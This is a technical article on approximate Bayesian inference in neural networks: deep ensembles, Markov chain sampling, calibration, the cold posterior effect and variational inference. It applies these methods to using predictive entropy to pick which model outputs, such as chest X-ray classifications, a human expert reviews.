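# Approximate Bayesian inference in large neural networks, and using predictive entropy to decide which outputs a human expert reviews

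## The posterior over a network's weights and why it cannot be computed exactly

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, called a point estimate, and every later prediction uses only that setting. Bayesian inference instead treats the weights as unknown quantities. The examples make some settings very improbable but leave many others plausible. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions from all the settings, and those that fit the examples better count for more.

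The posterior can help decide which cases a person should review. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort chest X-rays. The training images and their labels determine the posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights. Averaging the network's outputs over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution for each new X-ray, which assigns a probability to each diagnosis. A formula such as predictive entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several diagnoses, turns that distribution into a single uncertainty score. The hospital sets a threshold, and a radiologist reads every X-ray that scores above it. If the approximation to the posterior is poor, the score may be poor too, and the radiologist may spend time on X-rays that the network classified correctly.

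### Bayes' rule for weights

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network in one long list, and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs with their correct labels. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before looking at the data, often a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the labels in the training set. The denominator $p(D)$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior, $\int p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$. It does not depend on $\theta$, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

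For a new input $x^*$, the probability of an answer $y^*$ is then

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The first factor under the integral is the network's output when its weights are $\theta$. The second is how plausible that $\theta$ is given the data. If only two settings of the weights were plausible, equally so, and one gave pneumonia a probability of 0.95 while the other gave it 0.35, the integral would be 0.65. With a point estimate of the weights, the prediction would be either 0.95 or 0.35, depending on where training stopped.

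### Why the integral is out of reach

The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights. It can be solved exactly for simple linear models, but no exact solution is known for networks with nonlinear units. Approximating it on a grid quickly becomes infeasible as the number of weights grows. With ten values per weight, a network of twenty weights already requires $10^{20}$ evaluations, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that is small by current standards, has about 11 million weights.

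The constant $p(D)$ is also an integral over all the weights. The numerator can be computed for any single $\theta$, since one pass over the training data gives the likelihood and the prior is a formula. Two settings of the weights can therefore be compared exactly, because $p(D)$ cancels when one posterior value is divided by the other. However, the comparison does not show how much of the total probability either setting holds. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw weight samples by a random walk, requires only these comparisons.

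The shape of the posterior is a further difficulty, because its probability lies in many separate regions, or modes, with poor weight settings in between. A large share of these modes are copies of one another. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different $\theta$ that computes exactly the same function. If the neurons use the tanh function, flipping the sign of one neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of $M$ such neurons therefore has $M! \cdot 2^M$ equivalent settings. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that this comes to $1.31 \times 10^{254}$ for a single layer of 128 neurons.

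The copies add nothing to the prediction, because they all give the same output. Wiese and colleagues proved that integrating over one representative of each group gives the same answer as the full integral. In practice, though, the copies make sampling harder. According to *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019), they cause a random walk to reject most of its proposed steps, get stuck in one mode, and waste computation on solutions equivalent to ones it already has. Other modes compute different functions, and an average should include them. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that networks trained from different random starts can reach such modes.

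With large amounts of computing power, researchers have come close to the true posterior, but only for small networks. In the best-known attempt, cited by Laurent and colleagues, Izmailov and others (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run a very accurate form of MCMC on ResNet-20, a small classifier of thumbnail photographs.

### An average over samples

The general remedy is to replace the integral with an average over $S$ settings of the weights, $\theta^{(1)}$ to $\theta^{(S)}$, drawn from the posterior:

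$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta^{(s)})$$

If the draws are independent, the standard error of any one averaged probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt{S}$, which is about 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. This bound does not depend on the number of weights. The difficulty is in drawing the samples from the posterior. Deep ensembles, MCMC, variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation are all ways to get these samples, or passable substitutes for them, using different amounts of computation.

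Every method that averages this way needs $S$ forward passes (runs of the input through the network) per prediction, where a point estimate needs one, because each sample is a different version of the network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue for sampling in *Position*, but by their count some recent sampled networks take up to 1,000 times as long per prediction as a plain network, even with the passes spread over ten processor cores. They argue that, given a good starting point, producing the samples now takes about as long as ordinary training, and that the bottleneck is using them afterwards.

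### Confidence and calibration

A point estimate outputs probabilities too, so why not use those? They come from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ possible answers into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This formula does not tie $p_k$ to how often the network is right. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 0.88. Doubling them to 4 and 0 leaves the answer the same but raises its probability to 0.98. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by raising its confidence. They observed this in a 110-layer image classifier, whose error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the quality of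 its probabilities got worse.

A point estimate also leaves out the predictions of other weight settings that fit the training data equally well, and better training of the same kind does not fix this. On an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, those settings may give quite different answers.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the stated confidence,

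$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

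Say 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 average 0.70 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

Binned ECE is a proxy for the true ECE, and its value depends on how one draws the bins, so small differences in it deserve some suspicion. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data.

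Guo and colleagues' finding also holds less well for newer models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found several newer designs highly accurate and well calibrated. One was the Vision Transformer, which processes images with an architecture first built for language. Calibration error still generally grew as they corrupted the test images more heavily, though more slowly for the newer designs. A point estimate can be overconfident but need not be, so each model needs testing, especially on data unlike the training set.

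### A calibrated model can be useless for choosing cases

A model that is right on 80% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.80 on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot help select cases for an expert. Every case has the same score, so any threshold sends either all of them or none. If the expert has time for 200 cases out of 1,000, selecting by confidence is equivalent to choosing at random, which catches 40 of the 200 errors on average.

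In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compare two models with opposite strengths. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. B is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.40, yet a threshold of 0.5 perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

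B ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, and A does not. The common measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. B has an AUROC of 1, while A has 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Many recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence scores, so that 0.99 might become 0.90 and 0.80 might become 0.70. The scores become better calibrated, but the order of the cases doesn't change. As Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, an expert with time for 200 cases therefore receives the same 200 as before.

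Temperature scaling, the most widely used of these repairs, is a partial exception. It divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax. This cannot change how cases rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, but it can when there are more. Suppose one case has probability 0.60 on its top answer and 0.40 on one other, while a second case has 0.55 on its top answer and 0.045 on each of ten others. Dividing the raw scores by 0.5 raises the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.94, so the second case now ranks above the first.

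Studies disagree about how much temperature scaling helps. Galil and colleagues tested 523 image classifiers and found that it mostly improved the AUROC, often substantially. Rabanser and Papernot instead measured the distance from a perfect ordering and found that temperature scaling left it largely unchanged for three architectures on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. In their tests, averaging five independently trained networks reduced that distance the most. This result is a direct reason to care about the posterior predictive distribution here, since averaging over networks can reorder the cases.

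Calibration still matters, however. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) covers 25 medical conditions and reports that worse calibration on patients who had the condition correlated with smaller gains, or even losses, when the model set aside its uncertain cases. These patients are the rarer class, so an overall ECE can easily hide poor calibration on them.

### Do large models need any of this?

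Specialists in Bayesian deep learning disagree about how far it applies to today's largest models. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that large-scale AI needs it. They cited language models that give wrong answers with great confidence, and named deferral to a human expert as one use of a trustworthy uncertainty estimate. They conceded that cost was the main obstacle and that few people had tried such methods on language models. They also set the demanding standard that uncertainty estimates should cost no more than a point estimate, since the money might otherwise be better spent on a more accurate model.

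Aitchison (2024), one of their co-authors, makes the counterargument in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*. Developers often train language models on each piece of text only once. Every batch is then a fresh sample from the source of the data, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. The prediction that minimises the expected loss on new text, given the training data, is the Bayesian average. Ordinary training therefore already optimises for this average, and Aitchison expects no gain in calibration from adding explicit Bayesian methods to pre-training. The argument no longer holds when training repeats examples, as it often does when developers adapt a finished model to a small specialised dataset.

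In November 2024, researchers spent a week debating the role of Bayesian methods in modern AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, reports that Bayesian deep learning had often delivered less than it promised. One motion was "Bayes' theorem is broken for making predictions with large models". Its supporters said that Bayes' rule is meant for beliefs about things in the world, which network weights are not, and that priors over weights are frequently wrong. Opponents blamed the approximations and said the approach is still useful for updating a pre-trained model on little data. The two sides reached no consensus. A second motion was that Bayes is useless if it cannot scale to language models, and its opponents defended Bayes by citing small-data problems and scientific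 experiments.

Sommer and Rügamer have since narrowed the claim. They say the benefit for open-ended text is unclear, and they see more promise in language models used as classifiers, for example in medical triage, with sampling limited to a small set of added weights.

Aitchison's argument is strong on overfitting and calibration, but a method that aims at the Bayesian average may not reach it. The argument also does not establish whether disagreement between weight settings, which a point estimate cannot show, helps identify wrong answers, or whether it helps enough to justify $S$ forward passes.

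## Approximating the posterior with a set of networks: ensembles and Markov chain sampling

The easiest way to get several plausible settings of the weights is to train the same network several times from different random starts. The result is a deep ensemble, a set of good solutions that need not occur in proportion to their posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo is designed to sample solutions in that proportion, but it needs more computation. Ensembles were for years the practical choice, with Markov chain sampling as the reference standard, but some researchers now argue that the difference in computation has nearly disappeared.

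### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a number of networks $M$, five by default, and give each one its own random initial weights.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled into its own random order. The loss should be lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss has this property.
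3. Run a new input through all $M$ networks and average their probabilities.

An ensemble averages its members' predictions using the same formula that approximates the posterior predictive distribution, with separately trained networks in place of posterior samples. If the network predicts a number, each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Two members that predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, give a mean of 12 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

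Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random sample drawn from the data with replacement, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random initialization and random ordering of the data already produced enough variety among the members.

The members agree near the training data because the loss pushes them all towards the same labels there. Far from the data, the loss barely constrains the output, so networks in different modes extrapolate differently. In a toy problem with 20 noisy points on a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that averaging several networks helped most away from the points. But the members share an architecture and a training set, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and the averaged prediction is then wrong with high confidence.

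### Is an ensemble a sample from the posterior?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) instead treats ensembling as approximate Bayesian inference whose quality depends on how closely the distribution of trained weights matches the posterior.

An ensemble can be expected to match the posterior only loosely, for two reasons. Training drives each member towards the top of a peak in the posterior, so the ensemble leaves out the plausible weight settings around that peak. The average also counts every member equally. If one peak held 90% of the posterior probability and another held 10%, but training from random starts reached them equally often, both would contribute equally to the average.

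Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, showed that a deep ensemble found both peaks of a two-dimensional posterior but missed the spread around each. They derived a fix that adds the right amount of random noise to every training step of every member. This noise is very small when there are many training examples, so they regard an ordinary ensemble as close to the posterior in some sense, with a small bias.

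*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) describes a special case in which an ensemble matches the posterior exactly. The network has one hidden layer with just enough neurons to represent the true function, and it is trained on unlimited data. The posterior then shrinks to a single setting of the weights and its copies with the neurons reordered, and the ensemble converges to the same set. All these copies compute the same function, so the ensemble members make identical predictions.

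When a network has more neurons than the function needs, the ensemble no longer matches the posterior. One neuron can be split into two, with its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$ in one copy and $\sqrt{1-c}$ in the other, and the network's output stays the same for every $c$ between 0 and 1. The posterior therefore covers continuous surfaces, while the ensemble consists of isolated points. With unlimited data, the missing spread does not change the predictions, because every point on such a surface gives the same function. It can change them for real networks, which have limited data.

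Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggest why ensembles work well anyway. They estimated mutual information, the part of predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between weight samples, by retraining networks on randomly reweighted versions of the data. They then separated the effect of the reweighting from the effect of the random seed. The seed accounted for most of the total, and a deep ensemble captures that part. Their proof that the estimate approaches the true Bayesian value assumes that the data determine the weights uniquely. As Rügamer points out, this assumption fails in networks with surplus neurons, so the experiments support ensembles more strongly than the theorem does.

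### The cost and the cheaper variants

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training time, prediction time and storage of a single network. The networks can be trained in parallel, but the extra storage and prediction time are needed for as long as the system is in use. *Impact of Parameter Sparsity on Stochastic Gradient MCMC Methods* (Vadera, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) describes a small computer that runs object detectors at 5 to 40 frames per second. With 100 networks, it would process only 0.05 to 0.4 frames per second. One copy of a language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, and five copies take 80.

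A checkpoint ensemble saves the weights at several points during a single training run. Training takes no more computation than for one network, but the ensemble still needs $M$ times as much storage, and prediction takes $M$ times as much computation. Successive checkpoints tend to be similar because they lie on the same path. Raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles moves them further apart.

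A shared-backbone, or shallow, ensemble trains one large body with $M$ separate output layers. The extra output layers add little computation, because the body runs only once per input. But they all receive the same features, so if the body converts an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner into features typical of healthy lungs, every output layer is likely to make the same mistake.

BatchEnsemble lies between a shallow ensemble and a full one. All members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $m$ has two vectors of its own, $r_m$ and $s_m$, which rescale the entries:

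$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves storage, but the computer still has to calculate every member's prediction. Ensembles of small adapters on a frozen language model save storage in a similar way.

### One larger network instead of several

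A developer with enough compute for four networks could instead train one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the larger network can provide the same benefits, including those usually credited to disagreement among the ensemble's members.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. For an ensemble, this quantity splits exactly into two parts:

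$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose one member gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.35. Their individual uncertainties are 0.095 and 0.455, which average 0.275. Their disagreement adds 0.18, so the ensemble's total uncertainty is 0.455.

The team trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They tested each on ordinary test images and on images that were corrupted or came from other sources. Members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as most people expected, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared images with the same average member uncertainty. Disagreement rose because the members were less certain, and it added little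 information beyond that uncertainty about whether an image was unfamiliar.

One experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both reached a squared-error score of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were largely on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Ensembles in general did only as well on unfamiliar data as single networks that matched them on ordinary data. The same held for BatchEnsemble and for ensembles of mixed architectures.

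This result is also evidence against treating an ensemble as a sample from the posterior. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference does produce extra disagreement on unfamiliar data, even after the same adjustment. They still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

The later experiments of Jain and Bates are more favourable to ensembles. They showed that disagreement between members tracks most of a standard measure of model uncertainty, but they did not show that this measure adds anything to the output of a wider network, so this does not refute the objection. For expert review, the objection is about computation, since a wider network needs one forward pass where the ensemble needs several. But Abe and colleagues scored accuracy, probabilities and calibration, not how well uncertainty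 ranks wrong answers above right ones. Averaging five networks did improve that ranking in the tests by Rabanser and Papernot.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

Markov chain methods for networks start from a function closely related to the training loss:

$$U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$$

From here on, $U$ stands for this function. The first term is the loss summed over the training data, and with a Gaussian prior the second is a penalty on large weights. A low $U$ means a high posterior probability. The unknown constant $p(D)$ can again be ignored because it does not affect the gradient.

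Langevin sampling takes a gradient step and adds noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla U(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\, \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise for every weight. Without the noise, this is gradient descent and ends at a minimum. The noise keeps the chain moving, and over a long run the share of time the chain spends in a region approaches that region's posterior probability. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) note in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that an error proportional to the step size remains.

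If a single weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient is $\theta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9 and adds noise of variance 0.2. The chain settles at a variance of $0.2/(1-0.81) = 1.05$, about 5% too high. Successive values have a correlation of 0.9, so about 19 steps give as much information about the mean as one independent draw.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves the weights farther between samples. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes it by analogy with physics. The function $U$ acts as potential energy, and the sampler gives the weights a random momentum. It then follows the resulting motion for many small steps, each of which needs a gradient. The total energy, potential plus kinetic, would stay constant if the motion were computed exactly. Because the computed motion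 is approximate, the sampler compares the total energy at the start and end. It always accepts the new weights if the energy fell, and accepts them with probability $e^{-\Delta}$ if it rose by $\Delta$. A rise of 1 gives a 37% chance of acceptance. If the sampler rejects the new weights, the chain stays at the old ones.

Each gradient of $U$ requires a pass over the entire training set. To save time, most samplers for large networks estimate it from a minibatch, a small random subset of the examples. The estimate is right on average, but its random error adds noise that makes the chain spread too widely. Shrinking the step size over time counters this, because the error's effect shrinks faster than the chain's steps do. The minibatch version of HMC can instead use a friction term, which reduces the momentum and offsets the extra noise.

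The accept-or-reject test also needs the full training set, and minibatch samplers usually omit the test. In a network with many weights, the test rejects most proposals, and Sommer and Rügamer argue that too few samples do more harm than a small error from the step size.

Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019) made an early large-scale attempt in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, running a minibatch sampler on ImageNet. The sampler estimated the minibatch noise and reduced the noise it added by a corresponding amount. They had to remove batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current minibatch, because it introduces further noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave an accuracy of 93.9%, against 94.4% for an ordinary network with batch normalisation. The averaged probabilities were better, though, with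 a lower average loss (0.194 against 0.243).

### Why chains mix slowly

A chain mixes well if its samples soon stop depending on where it started and it visits all the probable regions. This is hard for network posteriors because they are much wider in some directions than in others. Suppose a second weight in the Langevin example has a posterior variance of 100. With the same step size, each step multiplies this weight by 0.999, and one independent draw takes about 2,000 steps. A larger step size would reduce that number, but the first weight would diverge once $\eta$ exceeded 2.

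The separate modes also make sampling difficult, because a chain rarely crosses the poor weight settings between them. Vadera and colleagues start from already trained weights, which avoids a long initial descent but leaves the chain in whichever mode training found.

Running several chains from separately trained networks combines the two methods. The different starts reach different modes, and the noise lets each chain explore the area around its mode. In Duffield and colleagues' two-peaked example, only this combination covered both peaks and the spread around them. A single chain explored one peak well but had trouble reaching the other.

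### Full-batch sampling as a yardstick

If a Bayesian method predicts badly, the cause may be the approximation or the posterior itself. Izmailov and others (2021) help to separate these explanations by sampling very accurately with full-batch HMC, which computes every gradient on all the training data.

On test data similar to the training data, the HMC average outperformed both ordinary training and deep ensembles. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to HMC's as those of minibatch Langevin sampling, and closer than those of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. An ensemble can therefore approximate the Bayesian prediction better than some methods that are Bayesian by design. Sommer and Rügamer point out that limited computing power restricted the experiment to a few chains.

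The HMC average did surprisingly badly under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data, and was often less accurate than an ordinary network on corrupted images. Izmailov and others explained why in a follow-up the same year. If a pixel is black in every training image, the training data don't constrain the weights attached to it, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise brightens that pixel in a test image, those random weights affect each sampled network's output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights towards zero, so the pixel has little effect.

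A new scanner can cause this kind of change. The hospital could use the extra disagreement between networks as a reason to send the image to a radiologist. But if it accepts the averaged answer instead, that answer may be worse than one from a point estimate, and a closer approximation to the posterior would not help.

### The cold posterior effect

Another puzzle came from experiments that deliberately altered the posterior. Wenzel and others (2020) found that networks often predicted better when they sampled from a sharpened version,

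$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta \mid D)^{1/T},$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at $T=1$, it is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as probable at $T=0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero the noise disappears from the Langevin step and only gradient descent remains. If the prior and likelihood were right and the samples accurate, $T=1$ should give the best predictions on average, so the improvement suggested that something was wrong.

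Researchers first suspected that a poor prior caused the effect. Later work, which Sommer and Rügamer summarise, attributes much of it to the choice of likelihood and to data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image). These copies still count as one observation in the formula, so the posterior is wider than the evidence warrants, and cooling narrows it. Aitchison argued in 2020 that careful labelling has a similar effect. Benchmark creators tend to keep images on which the labellers agreed, so the labels are more reliable than the standard likelihood assumes.

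Crude approximations to the posterior are another reason that cooling it can improve results. Duffield and colleagues trained a network with 2.7 million weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and varied the temperature for several methods. Methods that fit a Gaussian to the posterior did much better when cooled, while cooling had only a very mild effect on minibatch HMC. Running several HMC chains in parallel gave slightly better results than running a single long chain.

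Lowering the temperature brings the samples closer together, which reduces their disagreement and can lower the entropy of the averaged prediction. An entropy threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore send a different number of cases to the expert if the temperature changes.

### Has sampling become as cheap as training?

In 2026 Sommer and Rügamer argued that it has. They say that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the optimisation that found it, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. By this estimate, one chain needs the compute of about two training runs, and ten chains need about twenty. That is about twice the compute of a ten-member ensemble and twenty times that of a single network.

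For a small regression problem, they report that one chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks that took longer to train. The network had only three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For larger models, they collected results from several studies:

| Network and data | Weights sampled | Baseline | Mean log probability of the right answer, baseline / sampling | Other measure, baseline / sampling |
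|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 / −0.26 | Accuracy 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 / −0.77 | Accuracy 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights from one run | −0.56 / −0.31 | Calibration error 0.014 / 0.005 |
| Llama 3 8B, science textbooks | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | −4.20 / −4.40 | Out-of-distribution AUROC 0.80 / 0.95 |

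A mean log probability closer to zero is better. In the first row, the difference means that the right answer typically gets a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.74. Sampling improved the probabilities in all three image experiments but changed accuracy very little. The first baseline is also less accurate than the ordinary network that Heek and Kalchbrenner trained in 2019, which reached 94.4% on the same data.

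The Llama 3 row looks the most impressive, but its AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates Samoan statements from English ones, not wrong answers from right ones. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last attention layer of the language model on science textbooks, using ten parallel chains. They then removed the last word from each of 100 scientific statements and had the model complete them in English and in a Samoan translation.

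The figures of 0.95 and 0.80 come from different scores. The 0.95 uses only the disagreement between the ten sampled networks, which a single fine-tuned network cannot provide. The 0.80 uses the total entropy of the single network's prediction. When total entropy is used for both, the figures are 0.90 and 0.80. Because the baseline was one network instead of an ensemble of ten, the test does not show how much of the gain came from the sampling noise rather than from having ten networks. A single long chain gave no improvement, probably because it stayed in one mode. On the English statements, the sampled model's predictions were slightly worse than the baseline's.

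The table shows that sampling millions of weights is feasible and can produce better probabilities than strong alternatives, but not whether the chains reached the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee this for a large network with a realistic amount of computation, and they claim only a better approximation than the alternatives.

### Chains that only look settled

A chain's loss can level off before the chain has reached the posterior. Baglioni and colleagues trained networks to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss as the chains ran. In networks with six or more hidden layers, the loss fluctuated around a constant value, as it would in a chain that had reached the posterior, and then suddenly dropped on both the training and test data. It settled at a lower level, and the chains never returned to the higher one. With three of the four samplers,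 the drop came after up to millions of steps. With the fourth, a self-tuning form of HMC, it came after a few hundred much longer steps.

Four quite different samplers gave the same result, so a fault in any one of them is unlikely to explain it. The jump also became sharper in larger networks with more data. For comparison, an ordinary training run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in batches of 128, takes about 78,000 steps. A chain that runs for only that many steps could easily stop before such a jump.

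In most of the same study's experiments, however, independent chains agreed closely, even on individual test images and in networks with around a million weights. The jumps appeared only in deep networks with more training examples than neurons per layer. These were fully connected networks trained on a few hundred images or more, and it remains unclear how often such jumps occur in the architectures that Sommer and Rügamer discuss.

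The usual check for convergence can miss the problem. It compares several chains through a statistic, $\hat{R}$, which is close to 1 when the variation between chains is no larger than the variation within each. If all the chains are still in the same temporary region, $\hat{R}$ is close to 1 even though they have not converged. Comparing the weights directly is also uninformative, because two chains can hold the same network with its hidden units in a different order.

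Accurate predictions do not prove that a chain has converged either. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) reports a test in which four chains per sampler started from trained regression networks, all of which underestimated the noise in the data. The ZigZag family of samplers corrected the noise estimate from every start, while the Boomerang family stayed close to the starting weights and corrected it only partly. Even in the ZigZag chains, the prediction error was near its final value well before the noise estimate settled. A team that stops sampling once accuracy levels off could therefore get uncertainty estimates that are still too low.

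## Approximating the posterior with a fitted distribution: variational inference, dropout and Laplace

Instead of running a Markov chain, one can choose a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and find the member closest to the posterior, which takes less computation. One can then draw any number of independent weight settings from the fitted distribution. But a network's posterior is not Gaussian, so some error remains however long the fitting runs.

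Variational inference fits an approximate posterior during training. Monte Carlo dropout obtains one by randomly switching off units, which many networks already do, and the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the network's weights after training.

### The variational objective

Write $q(\theta)$ for the simple distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it lies from the posterior, and is zero only when the two are identical:

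$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ means an average over weights drawn from $q$. The formula contains the posterior, which nobody can compute, but Bayes' rule splits it into manageable pieces:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\bigr]}_{\text{expected loss}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}} + \log p(D)$$

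The constant $p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, so the $q$ that minimises the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior is also the closest to the posterior. This sum is called the variational objective. The expected loss is the ordinary training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. Minimising it alone would shrink $q$ to a single point at the best weights, as in ordinary training, but the divergence from the prior prevents this.

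For one weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under $q$, and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence is $\tfrac12(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. With $m = 0$, narrowing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 1.8 to 4.1. Training should therefore narrow a weight's distribution only if doing so lowers the loss by more than it raises the divergence.

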